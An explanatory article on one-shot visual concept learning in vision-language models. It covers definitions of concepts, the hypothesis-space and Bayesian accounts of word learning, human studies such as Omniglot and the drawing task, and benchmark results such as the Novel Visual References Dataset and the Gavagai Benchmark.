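# Can AI systems form new visual concepts from a single example?

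## What would count as forming a new visual concept

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text, and in some cases in images. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures with accompanying text, so most of what a user photographs will resemble something in the training data. One-shot learning concerns what happens when it does not: the model gets one example of something unfamiliar and has to go on from there. (With a handful of examples, researchers speak of few-shot learning.)

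In a typical test, the model receives one picture of an odd-looking object with a caption calling it a "dax", a word invented for the experiment so that it has no prior meaning. The model then sees altered pictures of the object, for example in another colour, with a part missing or with its outline bent, and must say which of them still show a dax. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, built a test of this form from 90 starting images, which they altered in eleven ways, with up to twenty steps each. In the version they also gave to people, participants see the original and an altered picture side by side and rate from 1 to 7 whether the same name could apply to both.

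A model that answers well on such a test may not have formed a new concept. Whether it has depends on what a concept is and how new this one was to the model.

### What the owner of a concept can do

A visual concept is a way of sorting images into those that fit and those that do not, which its owner can apply to images it has not met before. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, put this into mathematical form. An attribute is one visual property, such as striped or cat-shaped. Write V(I) for the set of attributes present in an image I. A concept c is then a nonempty set of attributes A_c, and the image shows the concept exactly when it has all of them:

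A_c ⊆ V(I)

If a dax is anything striped and cat-shaped, then a striped, cat-shaped teapot of any colour is a dax, but a plain grey cat is not.

The formula suits experiments because the experimenter knows the right answer for every image. It is narrow as a general account of concepts, since it excludes "striped or spotted" and doesn't allow for better and worse examples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how psychologists gave up a similar view, that concepts are definitions. Eleanor Rosch showed that people sort things by typical properties, so they count a penguin as a bird, but an unusual one that takes longer to classify. Other researchers found evidence that people also use stored examples and small theories about what makes a thing what it is. Most researchers now accept that people use all of these on different occasions.

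It is therefore safer to define a concept by what its owner can do and leave the inner workings open. Some philosophers hold that a concept is nothing more than a set of abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that, on this view, the concept of a cat might amount to the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about them. Critics reply that a list of abilities explains little about the mental processes behind them, and the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are representations in the mind. The disagreement matters little for designing a test, since both sides would look for much the same behaviour, but it matters more for explaining how a model passed.

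Four abilities are worth testing for. The plainest is classifying new instances: other daxes, in other positions and other light.

Rejecting near misses is harder, and a test can easily leave it out. Results on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, suggest how much it matters. The learner gets one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 drawings. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compares results for one neural-network method. Its error rate was 4.0% when the characters came from different alphabets and 6.0% when they came from the same alphabet and so looked more alike. Both figures depended on training with thousands of characters, many of them made by rotating real ones. When the method trained on only the original 964 characters, its error rate within an alphabet rose to 13.7%, compared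 with at most 4.5% for people.

Someone with a concept can also produce an instance of it. Lake and colleagues asked human judges to guess which new drawings of a character a machine had made. Their program represents a character as a procedure for drawing it stroke by stroke, and judges identified its drawings correctly 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Networks that had only learned to tell characters apart could not attempt the task. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes roughly this distinction between recognising patterns and having a concept. It says that a person who sees one picture of a strange two-wheeled vehicle can recognise others, sketch another, pick out the parts and imagine related vehicles, and that all these abilities come with the concept, without further learning.

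The last ability is to combine the concept with others. A learner who knows what a dax is should be able to understand "a dax with a broken handle" or "more daxes than cups". Many theorists think that having a concept requires being able to recombine it freely in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of sorting without this ability. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds r and l, but hearing it does not require any representation of r that they could use in deliberate thought. A model might likewise sort daxes reliably without being able to combine the concept with others.

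### How a picture reaches the language model

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a vision-language model into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder is a network that turns images into lists of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The language model does the remaining processing and produces the answer.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for how Google's Gemma 3 processes an image. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the lists of neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A final step converts the 256 remaining lists into image tokens, which have the length that the language model uses for pieces of text. *A failure of Imagination*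 (2026) describes a similar model, Qwen2.5-VL, in which the image tokens are placed among the words of the prompt and the language model draws on both as it writes its answer piece by piece.

Each of Gemma 3's image tokens thus represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If a dax differs from its near misses only by a small notch, some information about the notch has to remain after the encoding and averaging for the language model to tell them apart.

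According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), most modern models still build on a pretrained visual encoder, but a few feed image patches almost raw into the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) counts Gemma 4 12B among those few. Some part of the model still has to do the encoder's job, and the early layers of the language model do this in the encoder-free models that Chen and colleagues trained.

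Such a system can learn a new concept through further training or through in-context learning. If a developer trains the model further on pictures of daxes, its weights change, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The picture of the dax and its caption go into the prompt, and the model processes them along with the question. A concept learned this way lasts only as long as the prompt. The model also processes the dax with the features it already had, so anything new has to come from how it combines them.

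Two systems from DeepMind made the question testable. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick et al., 2021) introduced Frozen, in which an encoder was trained to feed pictures into an existing language model whose weights stayed fixed. Researchers could show Frozen a picture, call it a "dax" and immediately ask about another picture. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) did the same on a larger scale. With 32 examples in the prompt, the Flamingo model beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 standard tasks.

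### Two ways to pass without a new concept

Because similar images get similar lists of numbers, there is a cheap way to take the dax test: compare the new picture's list with the example's, and answer yes if they are close. Ogata and colleagues use a rule of this kind as a baseline. Their program has one picture that fits the concept, I⁺, and J pictures that do not, I₁⁻ to I_J⁻. It accepts a new picture I_q when

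cos(I_q, I⁺) > (1/J) Σ cos(I_q, I_j⁻)

Here cos, the cosine, measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The program outputs yes if, by this measure, the new picture is closer to the good example than it is, on average, to the bad ones, and it never works out which attribute matters.

One of their illustrations shows a white horse with a horn, wings and a crescent symbol. A single picture leaves open which of these features count, but suppose that the crescent alone makes something a dax. Then a black cow with a crescent is a dax, and a white, winged, horned horse without one is not. A system that judges by overall similarity would most likely rank the horse above the cow. People do not always classify by appearance. For example, children insist that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. A fair test therefore needs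 near misses that look very like the example, and true instances that look unlike it. If it has neither, a system can earn full marks by judging overall similarity alone.

Recall of a known category is harder to rule out. Tür and colleagues included an ordinary chair among their objects and named it a "blomwich". A model that recognizes the chair can answer every later question using the concept it already has. It will accept armchairs, reject stools and, if it can draw, produce a reasonable picture of a chair. The model would then show all four abilities after learning only a new word for a chair.

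Tsimpoukelli and colleagues acknowledged that their nonsense words stood for things such as cats and dogs, whose usual names may have appeared in Frozen's training captions. In a choice between two categories, with three pictures of each in the prompt, Frozen gave the right nonsense name 57.9% of the time. With the real names, it scored 66%. The gap is a rough estimate of how much accuracy Frozen loses when it has to attach a strange word to a category, not a measure of how well it forms a category it lacked.

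### Grades of novelty

How new a concept is depends on what the learner had before. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) takes a strict view, reserving "true" one-shot learning for a system that starts as a blank slate, with no exposure to any other data. No vision-language model could qualify, since all of them have been trained before they see the dax. No adult could either, and Lake and colleagues hold that people never learn anything from scratch in this way. It is more useful to ask exactly what the learner lacked before seeing the example.

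Sometimes only the name was missing, as with the blomwich.

In other cases the learner already knew all the attributes but had never combined them. Tür and colleagues made pictures of a lion covered in bird feathers, and of a creature that is half boar and half toaster. In the notation above, the concept is a set like {lion-shaped, feathered}. A model cannot succeed here by recalling a single category, because "lion" and "bird" each give the wrong boundary.

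Their dataset also has a group of 30 "fully novel" objects, meant to resemble nothing that exists. These probably belong in the same category as the feathered lion, rather than in a more novel one. Tür and colleagues produced them from written specifications, with a list of options for each of several kinds of attribute. One of the silhouettes is a "lopsided hourglass". A model that can represent lopsidedness and hourglasses has the concepts it needs to represent that outline, even if no such object has ever existed.

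The most demanding grade is a concept that depends on a feature or relation the learner had no way to represent. The attribute is then missing from the learner's version of V(I) for every image, and no set of the attributes it does have will separate examples of the concept from everything else. The training experiments of Ge and colleagues come close to such a case. They cut pictures into small squares, shuffled the squares, and measured how much worse a model then predicted the accompanying text. Early in training, after a billion tokens (pieces of text or image), shuffling made almost no difference to their small encoder-free models. On captioned pictures, it raised the prediction error by at most 0.03 nats (the unit they use for that error). Judging by its predictions, a model at this stage represents which pieces a picture contains but hardly anything about where they are. A large disc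 above a large square contains nearly the same pieces as the square above the disc, so the model would be unable to form a concept that depends on which shape is on top.

The same models did learn to use arrangement. After 40 billion tokens, shuffling raised their loss on captioned pictures by between 0.21 and 0.27 nats. But that learning took billions of tokens and constant changes to the weights, whereas the dax test gives a model one picture and keeps its weights fixed. Philosophers have long disputed whether any learning can yield more than new arrangements of old concepts. The practical obstacle for experimenters comes earlier, because to credit a model with a concept of this grade, they have to show that the feature was absent before the example. The model may well have represented the feature already, even if no earlier question gave it a reason to use it.

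## Why one example is ambiguous, and how people cope

One picture of a dax does not show what else is a dax. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known example of this difficulty. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, one of them says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a likely translation. But the speaker may have meant "animal" or "white". To find out, the linguist can ask "Gavagai?" when a dog or a white bird goes by, and see whether the speaker agrees.

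This kind of questioning cannot rule out some alternatives. "Gavagai" might apply to the attached parts of a rabbit, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so the speaker would agree on exactly the same occasions whichever the word meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that nothing can ever settle which object a speaker is referring to.

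Tests of visual concepts can set that stronger conclusion aside. If a visual concept is a way of sorting images, two readings that sort every image alike count as the same concept in the test. The remaining problem is that "rabbit", "animal" and "white" all fit the one example but sort other images differently. Children face this problem with almost every noun. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, consider a child who hears the word "dog" used for a Dalmatian. The word could cover all dogs, all Dalmatians, all spotted things, or all dogs except Labradors. Further evidence would rule out most of these, but a one-shot learner has to answer without it.

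### Counting the possible definitions

Ogata and colleagues took the name of their test, the Gavagai Benchmark, from Quine's example, and their definition of a concept, as a set of attributes that an image must have in full, allows an exact count of the possibilities. Given one positive example I⁺, any nonempty selection from its attributes might be the definition. The hypothesis space, the set of definitions a learner has to consider, is therefore

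H⁺ = { h ⊆ V(I⁺) : h ≠ ∅ }

Suppose the dax in the picture is cat-shaped, knitted and striped. These three attributes allow seven definitions of "dax", from "anything cat-shaped" to "anything cat-shaped, knitted and striped". In general, an image with n attributes allows 2ⁿ − 1 definitions.

Now suppose the learner also gets a negative example, a picture of something that is not a dax. If a definition's attributes are all present in that picture, the definition must be wrong, since it would make the thing a dax. With J negatives, the definitions that remain are

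H = { h ∈ H⁺ : h ⊈ V(I_j⁻) for every j from 1 to J }

Let the negative be cat-shaped, knitted and spotted. It removes three definitions and leaves four, which disagree about a striped wooden dog:

| A dax is anything that is ... | Possible after the negative? | Is a striped wooden dog a dax? |
|---|---|---|
| cat-shaped | no | |
| knitted | no | |
| cat-shaped and knitted | no | |
| striped | yes | yes |
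| cat-shaped and striped | yes | no |
| knitted and striped | yes | no |
| cat-shaped, knitted and striped | yes | no |

No single negative could have removed more definitions. A negative that shares m of the example's n attributes removes 2ᵐ − 1 definitions, and m can be at most n − 1, because an image with all n would be a dax. With ten attributes instead of three, there are 1,023 definitions at the start, and the most informative negative still leaves 512.

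More negative examples would not settle the meaning either, because they can rule out definitions that are too broad but not ones that are merely too narrow. Suppose that a dax is anything striped. To rule out "cat-shaped and striped", a truthful teacher would have to show something cat-shaped and striped that isn't a dax, and no such thing exists.

A second positive example can rule out some definitions. As Ogata and colleagues point out, the definition has to be part of every positive image, so it can include only attributes that all of them share. If the teacher shows the striped wooden dog and calls it a dax, "striped" is the only definition left. But the second example has to differ from the first in the right respects, since another striped, knitted cat would have ruled out nothing.

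With one positive and one negative example, the learner can reach "striped" only by assuming that a single attribute defines the concept. That assumption cuts the original seven definitions to three, and the spotted cat rules out two of those. In their test with artificial images, Ogata and colleagues chose the examples so that this assumption always leads to one answer. They calculate that without it, the examples don't determine the answer to a quarter of the questions, including every question whose right answer is yes. This is because each of those questions shows an image that, like the wooden dog, has only the defining attribute in common with the original example.

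A learner can sometimes classify a new object correctly without knowing which definition is right. A plain wooden dog is not a dax under any of the four remaining definitions, and a striped, knitted cat in a new pose is a dax under all of them. Ogata and colleagues call a set of examples sufficient for a set of questions if all the remaining definitions give the same answers. A test made up only of questions on which the definitions agree can therefore hide the ambiguity.

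The count of seven also depends on a fixed list of three attributes, and photographs don't come with such a list. The cat also has a size and a posture, sits on some surface, and is lit from some side. Each added attribute roughly doubles the number of possible definitions. A learner who considered every definition equally plausible would need a great many examples, which suggests that successful learners favor some definitions over others.

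### Learning from positive examples alone

People rarely get a clear set of negative examples. Parents say "dog" when there is a dog, but they don't list the things that are not dogs. In Xu and Tenenbaum's example, someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep", and then calls three more Dalmatians feps. Most people would now suspect that a fep is a Dalmatian, because if the word meant "dog", it would be an odd coincidence for the first four to be the same breed. Elimination alone would not support this inference, since "dog" fits all four.

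Xu and Tenenbaum explain this suspicion with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. For a hypothesis h about the word's meaning and a set X of examples,

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ in the hypothesis space. The prior, p(h), is how plausible the meaning was before any examples. The likelihood, p(X | h), is how probable these examples would be if the word had that meaning. Suppose the teacher picks n examples at random from the things the word covers. If it covers size(h) things, each of them has a chance of 1/size(h) of being picked, and so

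p(X | h) = (1/size(h))ⁿ

if every example falls under h, and 0 otherwise. Tenenbaum's name for this is the size principle. Narrow meanings make the observed examples more probable than broad ones do, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In a hypothetical world of 200 animals, 50 are dogs, and 10 of those dogs are Dalmatians. A new word can mean only "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", and the learner starts out thinking these equally likely. A single Dalmatian as the example has likelihood 1/10 under "Dalmatian", 1/50 under "dog" and 1/200 under "animal". Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 0.125, gives probabilities of 80%, 16% and 4%. The last two columns of the table show a different learner, who starts out thinking "dog" ten times as likely as either of the other meanings.

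| Meaning of "fep" | Members | Equal priors, one Dalmatian | Equal priors, three Dalmatians | "Dog" favoured, one Dalmatian | "Dog" favoured, three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 80% | 99.2% | 33% | 93% |
| dog | 50 | 16% | 0.8% | 66% | 7% |
| animal | 200 | 4% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.01% |

To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include poodles. For the learner who favours "dog", this total falls from 67% after one Dalmatian to 7% after three, even though the learner has seen no negative examples and ruled out no meanings.

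The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose a child picks toys out of a box without looking and asks whether each one is a fep. If the first three are all Dalmatians, the answer is certain to be "yes" under all three meanings, so it favours none of them. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the size principle is rational only to the extent that the examples are randomly sampled from the concept.

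It depends even more on the prior. Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner who gives equal priors to every possible collection of objects, including "this Dalmatian, two teapots and the moon". The size principle would then favour the smallest collection that fits, which contains only the examples. Averaging over all the collections wouldn't help, because each collection that adds a second Dalmatian to the first has a matching one that adds a teapot instead, so the learner would think the second Dalmatian and the teapot equally likely to be feps. To generalise at all, a learner has to start with nearly all its confidence on a small number of meanings.

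Adults behave much like the learner who favours "dog". Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students one or three photographs of things with an invented name, then asked them to choose the other things with that name from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the students chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the matches at the next level (other dogs) and 9% of the broadest matches (other animals). After three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the other dogs. They chose 91% of the other dogs after seeing three dogs of different kinds, and 87% of the remaining animals after seeing three different animals.

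The rise from 76% to 91% counts against the simpler explanation that people just assume a new noun names a middle-level category such as dogs. If they were sure of that from the start, seeing more dogs would not have changed their answers. According to UC Irvine lecture slides on the study, three- and four-year-olds gave similar but less sharply divided answers, and showed little preference for the middle level after one example.

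However, all these participants already knew what dogs and Dalmatians were. They had to work out which of their existing categories an unfamiliar word referred to, and those categories gave them the short list of hypotheses that the theory requires. Someone looking at an object from no category they knew would need another source for that list.

### How much a few examples can teach

In the examples so far, each picture had one word attached to it. A teacher can also attach several words to the same picture, and then a few pictures can teach a surprisingly large number of concepts. Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many in *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, for binary features, which an object either has or lacks.

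Suppose a teacher shows k objects and says, for each new word, which of them it applies to. With three objects, the pattern 100 means that the word applies to the first object and not to the others. There are 2ᵏ patterns of this kind, but only half as many features can be taught. Say that the first object is the only round one, and the other two are the only dashed ones, which gives the patterns 100 for roundness and 011 for dashes. A word that applies only to the first object could then mean "round" or "not dashed". To avoid such confusions, the teacher can use a pattern or its mirror image but not both, so k objects can teach at most

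2^(k−1) features

Since c binary features can occur in 2ᶜ combinations, the learner could afterwards describe up to

2^(2^(k−1)) different kinds of object

For four examples, the limits are 8 features and 256 combinations.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then tried to reach these limits with people. They drew four aliens that differed in features such as whether the body was round or the left antenna was dashed, and invented eight words for the eight features. Half of the 98 participants learned the words one at a time. For each word, they saw which of the four aliens it applied to, wrote down what they thought it meant and kept their notes. On average, they got 65% of the meanings right. They then saw 30 more aliens and ticked the words that applied to each. They got all eight words right for 40% of the aliens, compared with 20% for participants who had only seen the four aliens with their full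 descriptions. Random guessing would get all eight right for about 1 alien in 256.

So people can score well above chance, though most don't reach the limit, and individual scores varied widely. The researchers gave the same task to o1, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. It got 76% of the individual words right when it had worked through them one by one, and 50%, which is chance, when it had not.

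The number 256 is less impressive than it sounds, because the "concepts" are just the combinations of eight familiar features of the aliens, such as being round or solid. The four pictures also carried 32 separate pieces of information, since each of the eight words either did or did not apply to each alien. The experiment demonstrates efficient teaching by someone who chose the pictures so that no two features varied together.

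One of the words, "yolm", comes closer to one-shot learning. It meant that the tip of the right antenna was solid, which was true of all four aliens, so participants had no contrast to help them. Even so, 23 of 48 worked it out. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that these participants expected the word to mean something about as simple as the others and worth having a word for. They may also have noticed that the other two antenna tips already had words. With k = 1, the formula allows a single feature, and a learner given one captioned picture never has a contrast, like the participants guessing "yolm". The number of examples limits how much people can learn, but how close they get to that limit depends on what they expect words to mean.

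### What children take for granted

Psychologists have studied these expectations most closely in young children, who learn words at a rate that is hard to explain if they must consider every meaning on Quine's list. In a 1978 study by Carey and Bartlett, described by Xu and Tenenbaum, an adult showed children a blue tray and an olive-green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". After one or two such requests, many of the children concluded that "chromium" meant the green colour, and about half of those still remembered the word about five weeks later. Psychologists call this fast mapping. Heibeck and Markman later found that children could also learn words for shapes and textures from this sort of contrast.

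The adult's phrase "not the blue one" gave the child a negative example and showed that colour was what mattered. In other experiments, children had only a positive example, and they showed consistent preferences. Two-year-olds who learn a name for an object extend it to things of the same shape more readily than to things of the same colour, size or texture, a preference called the shape bias. Three-year-olds take a new word to mean a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. When they hear a German shepherd called a "fep", they are more likely to apply the word to a poodle than to a bone, even though dogs and bones are associated.

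Children also tend to assume that a thing has only one name. As Tür and colleagues describe, a child who hears an unfamiliar word will therefore attach it to whatever object has no name yet, an effect known as mutual exclusivity. Other studies they cite found that infants who cannot tell from one scene what a word refers to can work it out by comparing several scenes. Children watch the speaker, too. Xu and Tenenbaum report that by 18 months, a child who is looking at one toy when an adult looks into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!" will take the word to mean the thing in the bucket.

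Of the seven definitions of a dax, the shape bias picks out "cat-shaped" before any negative example arrives. The bias tends to help with words like "cup" and "dog" but mislead with words like "striped" and "wool". Xu and Tenenbaum see the same problem with the proposal that children expect a new noun to name a middle-sized category. If this expectation were a fixed rule, it would explain how children learn "dog" from one example, but not how they ever learn "Dalmatian" or "animal". They also note that psychologists disagree about whether children have this preference at all. They treat such biases as priors, which make some meanings more probable at the start but which enough examples can overturn.

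### Handwritten characters

Shape, taxonomy and the speaker's gaze are little help to a person who sees one letter of an unfamiliar alphabet. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built the Omniglot collection to find out how people manage and whether a machine could do the same. They had 20 people draw each of its 1,623 characters. In 2015 they compared people and machines on the harder form of the matching task, in which all 20 candidates come from the same alphabet and the match is drawn by a different person.

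People chose wrongly in 4.5% of trials. A conventional image-recognition network chose wrongly in 13.5%, and a network designed to judge whether two drawings show the same character did so in 8.0%. The researchers' own program, Bayesian Program Learning, had an error rate of 3.3%.

To create a stroke-by-stroke procedure for drawing a character, the program selects the number of strokes, builds each stroke from a library of short pen movements, and sets where each stroke starts relative to the earlier ones, for example at the end of the last stroke or partway along it. Each time the program follows the procedure, it varies the movements and positions a little, as a person's hand would, so one procedure produces many slightly different drawings.

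To recognize a character, the program runs this process backwards. It searches for several recipes that could plausibly have produced the single example. It then calculates how probable a new drawing would be if one of these recipes had produced it, allowing for the normal variation of handwriting, and chooses the character that makes the drawing most probable. A change in slant lowers this probability only slightly, because people's handwriting often varies in that way, but an extra stroke lowers it a lot, even if it alters fewer pixels.

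The program learned from other alphabets which variations are normal. Before the test, it was trained on the pen movements used to draw the characters of 30 alphabets. From these it estimated how many strokes a character tends to have, which movements are common, how strokes join, and how much two drawings of the same character differ. Its designers had also built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. So it needed only one example of each new character, but it had already been trained on hundreds of other characters, and it would not work for recognizing cats. The people in the experiment also had prior experience, from years of reading and writing.

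### Drawing a new member of a category

In a matching test, the experimenter chooses the possible answers. Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022), in *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, argued that people can also pass such tests by judging overall similarity alone, so they asked people to draw other members of the category instead.

The researchers designed eight outline shapes, each a body with up to five parts such as spikes or a curl, and tried to make them resemble nothing real. Seventeen people saw the shapes one at a time and, for each, drew twelve new objects that belonged to the same category but were not copies, producing 1,632 drawings in total. To check that these were not just careless copies, the researchers asked a second group to copy the shapes as accurately as they could, and a third group to say which of two drawings looked more like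 a copy. The third group chose the real copy in 95% of trials.

Fifteen other people then sorted 320 of the drawings by which of the eight shapes had inspired them. The sample covered the whole range from very similar to very dissimilar. The sorters were right 86% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Even for the quarter of the drawings that looked least like the original, they were right 79% of the time.

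Tiedemann and colleagues also examined which features of the original shapes people kept in their drawings. Straight-edged shapes almost always led to straight-edged drawings, and curved shapes to curved ones (the correlation was 0.99). The researchers' explanation resembles the suspicious coincidence of the four Dalmatians. A pen moving at random rarely draws a straight line, so a straight line suggests that whatever made the shape tends to make straight lines. People also mostly kept the shape's parts but changed their size, length or direction. When another group marked which parts of a drawing corresponded to parts of the original shape, the matches covered 71% of the original on average, compared with 18% when the drawing was based on a different shape. Swapping the most distinctive parts of two objects made the objects appear to swap categories.

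The researchers conclude that people infer a generative model from the single example, meaning an idea of the process that produced it, which they can reuse to produce variants. Lake and colleagues' pen recipes are one such model, worked out in detail. The drawings fit that account, but they also fit a more modest one that the researchers themselves describe as a possible strategy, in which people divide the shape into parts, change the parts somewhat, and put them back together. The sorting results don't show which account is right. The eight original shapes were very different from one another, and nobody had to reject a near miss, so a sorter could do well by picking the closest of the eight.

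The experiment had no right answer. The researchers had invented the shapes without giving them categories, so nothing in a shape made its spikes essential and their length incidental. The drawers and the sorters could agree only because they shared assumptions about parts, straight lines, and how things of one kind usually vary. One example is enough for a learner whose assumptions suit the concept, but not for other learners. If the researchers had secretly defined a category by the total area of the shape, the same 17 people would have confidently drawn hundreds of examples that were consistent with one another but wrong.

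## Attaching a new name to one picture, and how far models extend it

A model given one picture captioned "dax" has to link the word to the picture, so that it can answer "dax" when the object appears again, and determine where the word stops applying. A model that called every later picture a dax would label every dax correctly but fail completely at the second task, because it would also apply the word to everything else.

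Tür and colleagues designed the Novel Visual References Dataset to test both. It starts with 90 objects: 30 familiar ones, such as a wallet and a moose, 30 that combine two known things, and 30 "fully novel" ones, though these may not be new in the strongest sense. The altered versions bring the total to 19,176 images.

Five of the eleven alterations keep the object's structure but add noise, change the scale, pixelate or compress the image, or shift its colours. The other six change the texture, background, drawing style or outline, or add or remove parts. Most steps start from the result of the previous one, so an object should have lost ten parts by level 10 of part removal.

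The researchers tested three models with downloadable weights (Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B and Molmo2 8B) and two commercial ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They used three forms of question because a model's answers can depend on how it is asked. In the naming test, the prompt shows the original object with its invented name and four similar-looking pictures with ordinary one-word captions. The last picture is an altered version of the object, and the model has to complete its caption.

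For the downloadable models, the researchers also calculated how probable each model found the invented name as that last caption. If the name consists of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, its score is

(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, C)

where C is everything that comes before the name in the prompt. This score can change even when the model's written answer stays the same.

Finally, the models and 30 English-speaking adults rated pairs of pictures from 1 to 7. Each adult rated 80 of the 800 pairs, and each pair got three human ratings.

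### When models use the new word

All five models used the invented names least for familiar objects, more for combined objects, and most for fully novel ones. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to keep using a familiar object's usual name, such as "chair". Gemini 2.5 Flash used the invented names most.

Tür and colleagues compare this with the mutual exclusivity found in children. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) tested models for it more directly in *MEBench*. They showed the models scenes with familiar and unfamiliar objects and asked where the "dax" was. The models had only a weak tendency to pick the unfamiliar object.

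The naming results have a simpler explanation. When a model has to say what best describes a picture of a chair, "chair" is a good answer. A fully novel object has no ordinary name that the model could give instead of the invented one, and the invented name is the only caption in the prompt that fits. The high scores for novel objects are therefore good evidence of binding, but they don't show that the models expect each thing to have only one name.

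The models that adopted a new name mostly kept using it as the object changed, though less often the more it was altered. This decline was barely visible for Idefics3 and Molmo2. The probability scores were more sensitive, and fell in all three downloadable models as the alterations increased.

### Where people stop and models carry on

People's ratings fell fastest when an object gained or lost parts, followed by changes to its outline and to the drawing style. The models' ratings followed the same order. This greater sensitivity to structure fits the shape bias found in children. Most models' ratings stayed close to 7 after changes such as resizing, but Molmo2 gave ratings below 5 for some colour changes.

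The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order. Across 56 combinations of alteration and level, the correlation with people ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini. It varied much more within single kinds of alteration. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.40 for deformed outlines and −0.25 for changed backgrounds, though these figures are rough because each is based on only eight levels.

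A rank correlation also ignores how high the ratings are, and the models differed greatly from people in this respect. By level 10 of both part removal and shape deformation, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they rejected the name, while most models' averages were still between 4 and 6.

By the last level, people also rated novel objects two points lower than familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly differed. Tür and colleagues relate this to essentialism, the theory that people think of a category as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. But experience may be enough to explain the difference. People have seen chairs with missing legs and know they are still chairs, but they don't know which missing parts would matter for an unfamiliar object.

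The researchers suggest that the models mostly go by how alike the two pictures look, but their check supports this for only some models. They measured the similarity of each pair with CLIP, a vision encoder. As similarity rose from 0.6 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating rose from 40% to 90%, but Molmo2's rose by only 2%.

Nobody defined "dax", so a model extends the name "too far" if it extends it further than 30 English speakers do. That is a reasonable standard, since words are useful only if people apply them in roughly the same way. But failing to meet it is a different kind of error from giving a wrong answer to a question that has a right one.

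How readily a model accepts a name also does not always predict whether it will use it. GPT-4o mini's ratings were closest to people's in rank order, but it was the least consistent across tests. The correlation between its ratings and its use of the names was only 0.29, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A tendency to agree

The high ratings might have little to do with concepts. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question asserts will appear to extend every name too far. Survey researchers call this tendency in people acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to models.

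As a check, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of pictures of entirely different objects and asked, as before, whether both could have the same invented name. The model's most common answer was 3, "somewhat disagree", but in 30% of cases it answered 6, "agree". The human participants had each faced five similar checks, and none failed any.

A rating of 6 from Qwen2-VL is therefore weak evidence that it classifies an altered object as the same kind of thing. At least part of the gap between this model and people probably comes from how it answers questions.

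But simple agreement doesn't explain everything, because it should affect all pairs equally, and most of the 6s came when the second picture showed a fully novel object. Perhaps the model finds any name plausible for an object that has no name of its own, which would also fit its readiness to use invented names for such objects. The wording may have encouraged this, since in a sense anything *could* be called a dax.

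Asking the opposite question would help separate these explanations, because a model that merely agrees would say both that two objects could share a name and that they need different names. The question would have to be plain, since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* warns that "yes" is an ambiguous answer to questions like "wouldn't you agree?". The researchers ran their check on only one of the five models, so the size of the effect in the other four is unknown.

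### Faulty pictures and newer models

Image generators made the more complicated alterations, sometimes incorrectly. When the researchers checked 100 steps by hand, 18 were faulty because the intended change was missing or something else had changed too. For example, a step that removed one part might also add another. These errors make comparisons between kinds of alteration less certain. They are less likely to explain the gap between people and models, since both rated pictures from the same sequences. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the models tested and had also served as the automatic judge of whether each alteration was good enough.

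A more serious limit is that all five models date from 2024 or 2025. Ogata and colleagues ran the closest test of late-2026 models. Part of it uses photographs of 297 species that biologists have described since 2025. The model sees one picture of a new species and three of other species, then decides whether further pictures show the new one. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on pictures that show the new species and the accuracy on those that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

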